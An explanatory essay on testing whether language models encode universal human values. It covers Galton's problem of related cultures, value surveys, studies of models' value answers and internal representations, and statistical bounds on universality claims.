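# Testing whether language models encode universal human values when cultures are not independent

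## Universal values, related cultures and value surveys

Large language models often give much the same answer to a moral question whether it is asked in English or Swahili. Some researchers conclude that these models have learned universal values, meaning values found in all or nearly all human cultures. That may not follow, because cultures descend from common ancestors and borrow from one another, so agreement among forty of them may be no stronger evidence than agreement among a few independent ones. The answers may also agree because a single model produced them all, after training on texts that share sources across languages.

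Anthropologists have argued since 1888 about how to compare cultures that are not independent of one another. The problem came up that year in a discussion of a table of marriage customs.

### Tylor's table and Galton's objection

Edward Burnett Tylor wanted to show that anthropology could use numbers. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, he tabulated the marriage and descent rules of roughly 350 peoples and looked for "adhesions", his term for customs that occur together more often than expected by chance.

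One of the customs was teknonymy, the naming of a parent after a child. The Bechuana of southern Africa, for instance, called the missionary Moffat "Ra-Mary", father of Mary. Tylor found just over thirty peoples who did this. In twenty-two of them the husband lived with his wife's family, compared with the eleven that chance might have given. In fourteen the husband ceremonially avoided his wife's relatives, compared with the four that chance might have given. If about 30 peoples in 350 practise teknonymy, 45 practise this avoidance, and the two customs are unrelated, about 30 × 45 / 350 peoples, or a little under four, should have both.

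Tylor hoped to infer "causes acting over the whole range of mankind" from surpluses like these. According to the historian of anthropology George Stocking, in *Tylor, Edward Burnett* (1968), Tylor concluded from the whole pattern that societies develop from maternal institutions towards paternal ones. The inference about language models has the same form: peoples all over the world show the same thing, so the cause must lie in something they all have in common.

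The statistician Francis Galton was in the audience, and the institute's journal printed his remarks in the same volume as the paper. He pointed out that the tribes might have historical connections. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) reports his argument that if several tribes took a custom from one source, they hold duplicate copies of an original. Tylor's table counted every copy as a separate case. His argument depended on how many separate times the customs had come together, and nobody could tell that from a list of 350 peoples.

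Tylor knew that customs spread between peoples. In a book of 1865 he argued that anyone using customs to reconstruct history must first settle whether a similarity came from independent invention or from transmission, and he later took the resemblance between the Aztec game patolli and the Indian game pachisi as a sign of Asian influence on Mexico. Yet in his 1888 paper he treated the tribes as independent units. The anthropologist Raoul Naroll later gave the name "Galton's problem" to the difficulty of drawing conclusions from many cultures when their shared traits may come from common descent or borrowing. Because cultures resemble one another through history, a condition called non-independence, each adds less than one full observation.

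### Descent and borrowing

Cultures with shared ancestry resemble each other because they inherited traits from a common parent culture. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, give the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, two Pacific island nations more than 1,500 kilometres apart. Their languages and customs are alike because both peoples descend from one Polynesian population that lived over a thousand years ago. That population was a branch of the Austronesian family of cultures, which, according to the database paper *Pulotu*, began in Taiwan and spread as far as Madagascar and Easter Island. The settler colonies of the Americas likewise still resemble the European countries that founded them, so geographic distance is a poor guide to shared ancestry.

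Diffusion is the spread of a trait between cultures by contact, trade, conquest, religion or media. For example, Tonga and Tuvalu are both now overwhelmingly Christian, though their Polynesian ancestors were not. British Wesleyan missionaries took Christianity to Tonga in the 1820s, and the London Missionary Society, working largely through Samoan pastors, took it to Tuvalu in the 1860s. If a researcher found strong support for keeping the Sabbath in both countries, the two findings would have a shared source in British Protestant teaching and would not be independent.

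Neighbouring peoples can also become similar without copying each other, since they share a climate and a growing season and may have developed similar habits separately. Similarity between neighbours therefore does not prove diffusion, but it is a reason to hesitate before counting them as two independent cases.

Bromham and colleagues argue that researchers should check, trait by trait, whether related cultures still cluster. They accept that cultures can change fast, and that a few generations of new conditions can erase what people inherited. But skipping the check means assuming that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than Zimbabwe, which they call "ludicrously unrealistic" for most cultural traits. Claessens and colleagues found that national values do cluster among related cultures. Some clustering remains even in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186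 societies that anthropologists chose to avoid close relatives.

Most of the literature on Galton's problem concerns correlations, such as whether countries with more parasites are more authoritarian. But the problem also affects claims of universality, which usually rest on a count of the cultures that hold a value. Researchers often treat Italy and Spain as separate units, for example, although *From Text to Thought*, a paper on the use of linguistics in psychology, puts the overlap of their vocabularies at 80%. If Mexico and Argentina are added and all four countries prize loyalty to family, much of the agreement comes from the influence of Rome, Spain and the Catholic Church, so it is weak evidence of what a culture with no tie to any of them values.

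Under the definition used here, a value that missionaries had carried to every society on earth would still count as universal. Copying between cultures matters when someone uses a sample to draw conclusions about cultures outside it, or treats agreement as evidence of a cause in human nature.

### What value surveys measure

In survey research, a value is a general goal or standard that a person treats as important across many situations. Honesty is a value, while an opinion about a particular tax is an attitude because it concerns one object. Researchers cannot observe values directly, so they infer them from answers to survey questions. They may ask how important religion is in the respondent's life, which qualities children should learn at home, or how justifiable divorce is on a scale from one to ten. People do not always live by the values they report. A country's score is usually an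 average over its residents, so a score near the middle can mean that everyone holds a moderate view or that two halves of the population hold opposing ones.

The World Values Survey is the largest non-commercial project of this kind. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study, and its teams run a new wave about every five years. The Center for Political Studies says in *World Values Survey (WVS)* that the survey reaches over 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population. In the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, teams surveyed adults in 64 countries and territories, mostly face to face. The rules required an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in those with fewer than two million inhabitants and at least 1,500 in very large and diverse ones. Each team had to translate the questionnaire into every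 language spoken by at least 15% of the population. An eighth wave began in January 2024.

Much of psychology rests on studies of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced the label in 2010 to criticise how narrow the evidence was. The World Values Survey covers many other populations too, but unevenly. Only four of the 64 places in its seventh wave are in sub-Saharan Africa, while twelve are Spanish-speaking societies in the Americas. China, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan are separate entries, as are Great Britain and Northern Ireland.

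The survey's sampling rules account for dependence among respondents within a country. Many respondents live in the same sampled districts, so the rules use an effective sample size, which is the number of independently chosen respondents who would provide as much information as the people actually interviewed. The rules make no similar adjustment for resemblance between countries.

Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel condensed the survey's results into the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places each country on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Ten indicators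 determine a country's position. The vertical indicators include the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority and the acceptability of abortion. The horizontal indicators include happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition and the acceptability of homosexuality. Sweden lies at the self-expression end and Russia close to the survival end. The 2023 version covers 111 countries and societies, according to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023).

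The map groups countries into zones such as Protestant Europe, Orthodox, Confucian, Latin America and English-speaking. These names refer to churches, empires and languages, through which values are passed down and spread. The axes summarise how countries differ, so a value that every country held equally strongly would not affect any country's position, and the map could miss a universal value altogether. By 2018 Inglehart himself had concluded that a single factor adequately summarised modernisation, which casts some doubt on the number of axes. Other critics have objected that the map represents East Asian values poorly.

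The psychologist Shalom Schwartz based his theory of basic human values on needs that every society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. From these he derived ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Universalism here means concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, not that the value is itself universal. Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, pursuing power often means acting against universalism. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values.

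Researchers measure Schwartz's values with two main questionnaires. Respondents to the Schwartz Value Survey rate abstract items as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from "opposed to my values" to "of supreme importance". Respondents to the Portrait Values Questionnaire read short descriptions of a person, such as someone who considers it important to be rich, and mark how much that person is like them. Schwartz's theory holds that people across cultures recognise the ten values and experience the same conflicts between them, but that cultures may rank the values differently. Two societies could therefore fit the theory's circle of values equally well and still disagree about whether tradition should outweigh self-direction.

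### How researchers question a language model

Surveys like these were written for people, and a language model is a different kind of respondent. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to give models psychological tests, describes a language model as essentially a complex system of equations. Given some text, the equations assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

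The numbers inside the equations come from training, which has two phases. In pretraining, a computer runs the model over an enormous collection of books, articles and websites, and at each step adjusts the numbers to make the token that came next more probable. Nobody labels the passages as right or wrong. The resulting base model continues a text in whatever way its training text makes likely, and that training text includes sermons, legal codes and quarrels on internet forums. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a much smaller set of material, such as example answers written by people or people's ratings of the model's outputs. This phase turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, and developers also use it to try to align the model's behaviour with human values as they understand them.

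A chatbot's answer to a moral question therefore depends partly on the very large and uneven group of people who wrote the pretraining text. It also depends on the far smaller group who wrote the examples, gave the ratings or set the rules for the examples and ratings.

Elicitation means prompting a language model to get its answer to a value question. In the simplest case, a researcher copies an item from a human survey, such as the one on whether divorce is justifiable, adds an instruction to reply with a number from one to ten, and records the number. To compare languages, the researcher repeats this with translations of the item. The model may choose its tokens partly at random, so careful researchers ask the same question many times, set the model to always take the most probable token, or read the probabilities of the ten possible replies directly. They must also decide whether to offer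 fixed options or let the model write freely.

The wording of a prompt determines what the model's answer shows. Researchers use country-free prompts, which are value questions that name no country, to find a model's default answer. If the prompt tells the model to reply as a typical Egyptian would, the answer reflects the model's picture of Egyptians, and a good score shows that the picture is accurate. A model could reproduce the opinions of sixty nations this way while its default answers matched only one.

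It is harder to say what a model's default answer represents. Ye and colleagues take no position on whether anything underlies it. They define a model's values as regular patterns in its output that a test can measure, and they leave open whether a construct such as "values" means the same thing in a model as in a person. For example, a model's answer to an item on the importance of God in one's life is hard to interpret, because the model has no life for the question to be about. Ye and colleagues also raise the problem of data contamination, in which a model may have seen the test items during training and may simply repeat what it memorised. The World Values Survey's data are free to the public, and thousands of publications discuss the results, so a model's answer to one of its questions may partly reflect the survey itself.

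## Stating which universal is claimed

The sentence "language models encode universal values" can mean at least nine things. "Universal" may mean that every culture holds a value, that every culture ranks a set of values in the same order, or that the same values are compatible or in conflict in every culture. "Encode" may refer to a model's answers, to the numbers it computes while producing them, or to its training text. A study that supports one of these readings may be irrelevant to the other eight.

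### Presence, rank and relations

The weakest claim about universality is that a value is present everywhere. Loyalty to family meets this standard if people in every culture treat it as important, even if some rank it far above honesty and others far below. A culture whose members saw nothing good in family loyalty would count against the claim, but a single exception would not refute it, because the definition used here requires only all or nearly all cultures. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* makes the same allowance for personality traits, noting that few regularities hold without exception, so many psychological universals are "near universals".

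A claim that all cultures rank values in the same order is easier to refute than a claim that all cultures hold those values. If one culture ranks independence above obedience and another ranks obedience first, both values may still be present in every culture, but their order is not universal.

Cultures can rank values differently and still share the same relations between them, as Schwartz's theory allows. His circular model of values predicts that people who prize tradition tend to care less about self-direction, so a culture in which people who prize one also tend to prize the other would be evidence against it. Cultures can also share a ranking without sharing these relations, because a ranking comes from averages and relations come from differences between individuals.

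Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine drew a finer distinction in *Psychological Universals* (2005). They compared mental attributes to tools and asked whether people everywhere have the tool, use it for the same purpose, and use it equally readily. An accessibility universal meets all three conditions, a functional universal only the first two, and an existential universal only the first. A nonuniversal, such as the ability to calculate with an imagined abacus, is missing from some cultures. By this scheme, purity would be only an existential universal if people everywhere grasped the idea but some applied it to food and others to sex.

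A language model reaches the existential level too easily. It can write a competent defence of duelling, or of almost any other practice discussed in its training text, so its ability to argue for a value shows little. An interesting claim has to be about what the model's answers favour when the prompt doesn't specify whose side to take.

### Where a model might encode a value

A model's answers are the easiest to examine, but they can change with the wording of the question. Researchers can also examine the model's internal representations. As a model processes a text, each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) produces a long list of numbers called activations. A model represents a value internally if some pattern in these numbers reliably accompanies text about that value. A model can represent a value without favouring it, since it also needs some representation of cruelty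 to recognise a cruel act.

A claim about training text is a claim about the people who wrote it. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) put the English share of OpenAI's training data at 93% and warn that people mistake the values of WEIRD societies for universal "human" values.

For each combination, the table gives an observation that would count against the claim.

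| Claim | In answers | In internal representations | In training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value is present everywhere | The model's default answers dismiss the value, or endorse it only in some languages | No pattern separates text about the value from otherwise similar text, or a pattern that works in English fails in Swahili | Writers from some cultures show no concern for the value |
| Values rank alike everywhere | The order changes with the language of the question, or departs from the order that people give | When two values conflict, the pattern with more influence on the answer differs between languages | Writers from different cultures give priority to different values |
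| Values relate alike everywhere | Prompts that raise one value do not lower the values that oppose it among people | Distances between the patterns differ between languages, or do not match relations among people | In some cultures, writers who praise one value are no more likely to praise its neighbours |

Each combination also contains a claim about people, which can be false even when the claim about the model is true. For example, a model might perfectly reproduce the ranking in a human survey even if that ranking holds in only half the world.

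### Counting people, countries or lineages

Whether a value is universal also depends on what the researcher counts. Suppose a survey covers the twelve Spanish-speaking societies in the World Values Survey's seventh wave, together with Japan, Turkey and China, and that most people hold some value in every society except Turkey and China. The value has a majority in thirteen of the fifteen societies, which looks close to universal. A researcher who counts lineages, meaning lines of descent from a common parent culture, might treat the Spanish-speaking societies as one case and arrive at two out of four. A researcher who counts people would find that only about a quarter of them live where the value has a majority, because China has more inhabitants than the other fourteen societies together.

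Each of these counts can be right, depending on the purpose. A company that wants its chatbot to suit as many users as possible should count people. Someone who wants to infer a cause in human nature should count something closer to lineages, for Galton's reason. Heine takes a similar view in the Leakey Foundation's *An interview with Steven Heine looking for human universals*, where he calls a similar response in two very different cultures good evidence for universality, or at least a good starting point.

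*Conceptual and methodological issues* points out that a pattern can also be universal across cultures without being universal across persons. Psychologists find the five broad dimensions of personality by calculating which traits go together across many people. The result may hold in every culture without describing any individual. Schwartz's circle is also a pattern of correlations across people, which makes it difficult to look for in a model, because one set of default answers from one model gives a ranking but no correlations.

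### Four explanations of a value found everywhere

A shared human psychology could explain why a value is present in every culture. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes researchers who believe that humans inherit mental mechanisms specialised for learning and enforcing social rules. One of their arguments is that every known culture has such rules. They mostly leave open whether any particular rule is inborn.

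The second possibility is repeated invention, where societies that face the same problem may independently invent the same solution. Heyes proposes that people inherit only general-purpose learning processes, which many species have, and that children develop the specialised part of rule-following by interacting with other people. If so, every society might have norms because each has to get its members to cooperate. The theory of morality-as-cooperation draws on both inherited and invented solutions to problems of cooperation.

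Common descent can make a value universal without an inborn disposition or a recurring problem. If an ancestral population held a value before its descendants dispersed, and they all kept teaching it to their children, it would now be everywhere. Diffusion could produce the same result in a few centuries. Heine recalls that when the psychologist Paul Ekman found that people in Western cultures agreed about which emotions faces express, critics suggested they might have learned this from watching each other.

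When cultures differ on a value, these explanations imply different patterns. Descent should make the value follow language families, and diffusion should make it follow trade routes and missions. A value that societies invent repeatedly should be rarer where the problem it solves is absent. But if every culture holds the value, there are no differences to compare, and all four explanations fit equally well. A near-universal with a few well-documented exceptions can therefore be more informative than a perfect universal. For a perfect universal, researchers need other evidence, such as historical records, studies of young children or contact with isolated peoples. More than one explanation can also be true of the same value, since missionaries may succeed best with values that people already find attractive.

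Describing a value more broadly also makes it easier to find in every society, but makes the finding less informative. Heyes notes that most societies prohibit killing and assault and encourage sharing, yet differ widely in how much violence they tolerate against women and outsiders. Researchers might therefore find "do not harm others" everywhere, but not "do not harm strangers".

Convergent moral reasoning across a model's languages needs none of these four causes, since a single model produces all the answers.

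### Schwartz's values in models' answers

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested both how models' answers rank values and how the values relate to one another. They gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with three items for each of Schwartz's nineteen values, and compared the results with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. All six models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

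Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. The basic prompt asked only how much each person in the questionnaire was "like you". Three others told the model to answer under a given name, as someone with a given age, gender, job and hobby, or as a character it had made up. The Value Anchor prompt told the model to answer as a person with one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Rozen and colleagues ran everything at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is.

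To compare rankings, they averaged the scores for each value and correlated the resulting order with the human order. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical. Many combinations of model and prompt exceeded 0.8, and the Value Anchor prompt gave between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-4 under the basic prompt was the exception. It ranked obedience to rules first, while people rank it sixteenth, and it ranked care for people close to oneself eighteenth, while people rank it first. The basic prompt comes closest to asking for a default answer, so this result seriously undermines any claim about GPT-4's own ranking of values.

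To measure the relations between values, Rozen and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair correlated across the 300 runs. They placed the nineteen values on a plane, with strongly correlated values close together. Human answers plotted this way form a rough circle. The team rotated and shifted each model's plot to fit the human one as well as possible, then added up the squared distances between matching points, so zero means a perfect fit. The basic prompt scored between 0.42 and 0.92, and the Value Anchor between 0.10 and 0.23.

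The basic prompt did poorly partly because a model that gives nearly the same answers 300 times leaves almost no variation to correlate. In one Gemma model at temperature zero, some values did not vary at all, so their correlations could not be calculated.

The Value Anchor creates the missing variation by naming each of the nineteen values in turn. In five of the six models, scores then fell smoothly with distance from the named value around Schwartz's circle. The models had evidently learned which values go together, and they may have learned this from ordinary writing or from the many publications that describe the circle. But naming a value was not always necessary. At the higher temperature, GPT-4 fitted the human plot as well with made-up characters (0.22) as with the Value Anchor, and the larger Gemma model did slightly better with random ages, jobs and hobbies (0.15) than with the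 Value Anchor (0.17).

Rozen and colleagues conclude that models tend on average to agree with the human ranking, and that the models' answers suggest "a deeper, implicit understanding of human value structures". They do not know whether this comes from pretraining or fine-tuning. They use the phrase "universal value hierarchy" for the similarity of human rankings across cultures, and do not claim that models hold the values of all cultures. Their design could not support that claim, because it treats the 49 groups as a single benchmark. A model could fit some groups well and others badly without affecting the result.

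### Moral foundations inside models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for values in the models' activations. They started from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into the distinct concerns of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A rival theory reduces them all to perceived harm.

Yu and colleagues tested 14 models on roughly 200 one-sentence scenes for each moral foundation, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. As a control, they added scenes of people breaking mere conventions. Another model wrote most of the scenes, and experts checked them. The team recorded each model's activations at the last token of each scene, then subtracted the average for the control scenes from the average for, say, the care scenes. The difference is a direction in the space of possible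 activations, and a text whose activations lie further along it resembles the care scenes more.

The test on ordinary language used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, and for all five foundations, the labelled texts tended to lie further along the matching direction than the control texts did. The separation was modest. In the median base model, a text about authority, the clearest foundation, scored higher than a control text about 61% of the time, and a text about loyalty did so about 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even these figures come from whichever layer separated the texts best. The directions existed before fine-tuning, which strengthened some and weakened others.

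Yu and colleagues then added varying amounts of each direction to the activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. This is better evidence than the Reddit test because it shows that the directions affect the models' answers.

The foundations did not follow the theory's usual grouping, which puts care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness lay closer to authority than to care, and in 12, sanctity stood apart from the rest. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in every model. So although each of the five foundations differs from convention, they do not all clearly differ from one another. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that the grouping also varies among human societies, and they treat it as "a variable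 property rather than a universal template".

Their paper describes the encoding in base models as "universal" across seven models, not across the world's cultures. They conclude that a moral structure with several dimensions can emerge from the statistics of language alone, and that this gives computational support to theories with more than one moral concern. They caution against reading the results as a direct test of how human morality works. Their texts were mostly English, and they leave open whether the same directions would appear in other languages.

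One of their smaller findings suggests why that matters. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into many components, each active on only a few kinds of text. In one Llama base model, two of the rare components for sanctity responded to writing about the religious and moral education of Christian children. A model's working representation of sanctity can therefore come partly from one religious tradition.

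### UniVaR's map of differences

In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed UniVaR (Universal Value Representation) to compare the values of any models in any languages. "Universal" describes the tool's intended reach, but the name can be misread as a claim that the values themselves are universal.

They collected 87 values from sources that include Schwartz's theory and the World Values Survey, and used models to write questions about them. Removing irrelevant questions left 4,296, and adding paraphrases brought the total to 21,480. They translated the questions into 25 languages, asked 15 models the questions in the languages each supported, and translated the answers back into English to remove obvious traces of the original language. They used about a million question-and-answer pairs from eight of the models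 for training, and used the other seven models as a check.

UniVaR is a smaller network that turns an answer into a list of numbers. It was trained to give similar lists to answers from the same model in the same language, and different lists to answers from any other pairing of model and language. GPT-4 in English and GPT-4 in Chinese therefore count as two separate holders of values. This assumption comes from earlier research, and the study is not designed to test it.

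There were 127 such pairings of model and language. Given a single answer to a new value question, UniVaR identified the right pairing about 20% of the time, compared with under 1% by chance and about 4% for the best general-purpose tool on the same test. Its performance dropped sharply on questions that have little to do with values, such as requests for computer code. Style and quirks of translation therefore do not fully explain its results, though they may contribute.

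When Cahyawijaya and colleagues plotted the results, answers in the same language clustered together even when they came from different models. Chinese, Japanese and Korean were near one another, as were Arabic, Indonesian and Malay, while English was some distance from French and German. The researchers compare this layout to the Inglehart–Welzel map. In one example, ChatGPT stressed freedom of choice about vaccination in English and social responsibility in Chinese. The models Aya and JAIS, whose developers used a lot of translated text, gave more similar answers across languages.

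These differences are evidence against the claim that models express the same values in every language. They provide little evidence about whether some values are present in all the languages, because UniVaR, like the Inglehart–Welzel map, can miss shared values. Training did not reward the network for recording a value that every model expressed equally in every language. English and Chinese could therefore be far apart on UniVaR's map even if the answers in the two languages agreed on most of the 87 values.

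## Counting independent cultures

The oldest answer to Galton's problem is to compare only societies that have had little contact with one another. If each society in a sample had developed its customs independently, researchers could count each one as a separate observation. Anthropologists have tried hard to assemble such a sample but have never succeeded.

### The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample

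Murdock and White (1969), in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, began with more than 1,250 societies, including most of those that ethnographers had described adequately. They grouped neighbouring societies with nearly identical cultures into clusters, then joined clusters with weaker but still suspicious similarities into 200 "sampling provinces". From each province they took one society, usually the one with the best ethnographic record. They left two provinces, ancient Egypt and Tasmania, unrepresented because they could not tie them to a particular place and date. They split two others in half and dropped fourteen that seemed too similar to another province. That left 186 societies, spread fairly evenly over six regions of the world.

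Each entry describes one people at one place and date, such as the Aztec in 1520 or the Copper Eskimo in 1915. Murdock and White generally chose the earliest date with good records, because contact with Europeans had been making cultures everywhere more alike. For the same reason, they left out eight colonial powers, including the English, French and Spaniards, whose cultures had influenced the peoples they governed or converted. About 89% of the data points in the sample's current digital edition, the *D-PLACE dataset derived from Murdock and White 1969 'Standard Cross-Cultural Sample'* (2025), describe life in 1950 or earlier. The sample is therefore more useful for finding values that predate television than for checking a language model against people alive today.

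Even this sample includes many related societies. Murdock and White counted 85 of the 186 as the only representatives of their language family or of a major branch of it. Speakers of separate branches have normally lived apart for well over 2,000 years, so Murdock and White treated these 85 as free, or nearly free, of common origins. The other 101 each share a branch with at least one other society in the sample, and 13 of them come from the branch of Niger-Congo that includes the Bantu languages.

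Murdock and White also measured how much resemblance remained. They arranged the societies in a chain that zigzags across the map, placing each one, where possible, between the two most like it. They then scored pairs of societies on language, economy, political organisation and rules of descent, giving 0 for a match and 2 for a complete difference on each. Random pairs would average a total of 5.80. Neighbours in the chain averaged 4.18, which was closer to the random average than the 3.28 for 220 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large ethnographic archive, but still far from it.

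Murdock and White next compared societies two places apart in the chain, then three, and so on. The total score reached the random range only when the societies were nine places apart. To remove historical influence on language and social organisation, a researcher would have to keep only about every ninth society, or roughly 20 in all. They considered this too few for reliable correlations. In the full sample, farming and government above the village level correlate at 0.457. With only 20 societies, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to pass the conventional 5% significance test, so one of this size would barely pass.

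In notes added to the online edition in 2002, White warned against assuming that dependence always inflates correlations. When he and Murdock spaced the societies out, the correlation between farming and government rose to an average of 0.527. He still advised researchers to reduce the sample size in their significance tests whenever related or neighbouring societies resemble each other. Similarly, counting related cultures separately may leave the percentage of cultures that hold a value about right but make it look far more certain than it is.

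Linguists faced the same problem. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) reviews four decades of attempts to build samples of unrelated languages. One sample from the 1980s allowed at most one language per known family and one per cultural area, and contained 50 languages. But three of them, the African languages Ingassana, Maasai and Songhai, may belong to a single family. Other families surely have common ancestors too ancient to reconstruct. The linguist Matthew Dryer acknowledged that the whole world might be one area in which linguistic features have spread.

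Dryer's solution was to divide the world into five large areas and accept a pattern only if it appeared in all of them. If a coin toss decided the result in each area, all five would match the prediction about 3% of the time. At least four would match about 19% of the time, which helps explain why Dryer called four out of five only a "trend". Macklin-Cordes and Round conclude that sampling can never achieve independence and wastes most of the data. They prefer to keep all the languages and include their family relationships in the statistical model.

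### What a perfect record proves

Suppose that a researcher has somehow found *n* independent cultures, drawn at random, and that every one of them holds a certain value. Some cultures outside the sample may still lack it. Let *p* be the share of all cultures that do. A randomly chosen culture holds the value with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* hold it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the luckier the researcher must have been to meet no exception. The 95% upper bound is the exception rate at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

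(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 60 cultures, the number in the best-known test of morality-as-cooperation, the exact bound is 4.9%. Even if all 60 were independent, one culture in twenty could lack the value without making the perfect record very surprising. For Dryer's five areas the bound is 45%, so finding the value in all five may be good evidence of a tendency but is very poor evidence that exceptions are rare.

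If all 186 societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample held a value, the formula would give a bound of 1.6% for 186 independent cases but 14% for only 20. The right figure probably lies in between, since the societies a researcher would discard are not perfect copies of the ones kept. It also depends on the trait. Resemblance in economy faded after four places in the chain and resemblance in rules of descent only after ten, so the same 186 societies count as more independent cases for some questions than for others.

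Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that the rule of three does not use what people already know. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, although the agent it replaced caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible rate was before the data came in, and updates it with the data. With a prior based on experience with the old agent, their upper bound fell to 0.11%.

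A supposedly neutral prior does not remove this large difference. With a prior that treats every exception rate as equally plausible, the bound for 60 independent cultures is 4.8%, almost the same as before. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and lowers the bound to about 3.1%. Winkler and colleagues found that other priors of this kind can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. They advise researchers to use the information they have and be open about it. For a moral value, that could mean checking how often similar values once thought universal turned out to have exceptions.

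### The effective number of cultures

Fedzechkina, Newport and Jaeger write that shared ancestry and contact "drastically reduce the effective sample size" for testing universals of language. The effective number of cultures in a sample is the number of independent cultures that would give as much information as the related ones sampled. It is analogous to the World Values Survey's effective sample size for respondents. Survey statisticians have a simple way to estimate the effective number of cultures.

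Suppose that *n* cultures fall into clusters of *m* relatives each. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two members of the same cluster. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always agree. If all the cultures were independent, the variance of the sample average would be the variance of a single culture divided by *n*. But each culture also has *m* − 1 relatives in its cluster, and its correlation with each of them adds to the variance. The total grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, called the design effect. Dividing by it gives the effective number:

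effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For 60 societies in 12 clusters of five, with ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the effective number is 60 / 4.2, or 14.3. If all 60 societies hold the value, the upper bound on the exception rate is about 19%, compared with 4.9% if the societies were independent. The table gives results for other correlations.

| Correlation within clusters (ρ) | Effective number of cultures | Upper bound on exceptions |
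|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 33.3 | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 13.9% |
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 18.9% |
| 1 | 12 | 22.1% |

Adding more societies from the same families would hardly help. With 50 societies in each of the 12 clusters and the same correlation of 0.8, the sample would grow to 600, but the effective number would rise only from 14.3 to 14.9. Adding 12 new clusters of five societies each would double the effective number with just 60 more societies. A few more field studies would therefore be more useful in families that the sample has missed.

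This calculation is approximate because the design effect describes the uncertainty of an average, while the zero-exceptions bound depends on the chance of finding no exceptions, which can differ between samples with the same ρ. Suppose each cluster has an 80% chance that all five members copied their common ancestor, and that otherwise the members settled the matter independently. The correlation between members is still 0.8, but the exact bound is about 14%, not 19%. The formula can also overstate the number of independent cases, because it treats the clusters as unrelated. If missionaries from one church reached all 12 clusters, the sample may contain fewer than 12 independent cases.

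Choosing ρ is a bigger problem. Statisticians estimate it by comparing the variation between clusters with the variation within them. When all 60 societies hold a value, there is no variation of either kind, so the estimate is zero divided by zero. Researchers therefore have to estimate ρ from comparable traits that do vary, preferably other moral values in the same societies.

Traits further from morality give only a rough idea of ρ for moral values. Murdock and White found correlations between neighbours in their chain of 0.351 for farming and 0.316 for government above the village level. Using 0.35 as ρ in the example would give an effective number of 25 and a bound of 11%. But a moral value may follow descent much more closely than farming does if parents teach it with unusual care, or much less closely if every society works it out for itself. How closely values follow descent is part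 of what the researcher wants to find out, so picking a single ρ partly assumes the answer. It is safer to give the bound for a range of ρ, as the table does.

### Can any sample establish an exceptionless universal?

Piantadosi and Gibson (2013), in *Quantitative Standards for Absolute Linguistic Universals*, argue that comparisons between languages can very rarely justify the conclusion that all languages probably share a property. Linguists have often drawn this conclusion when every language examined so far had the property, and have suggested that the human mind may require it. Piantadosi and Gibson worked out two standards of proof, one frequentist and one Bayesian. A strict universal could pass either in principle, but they found the number of independent languages required "generally unachievable".

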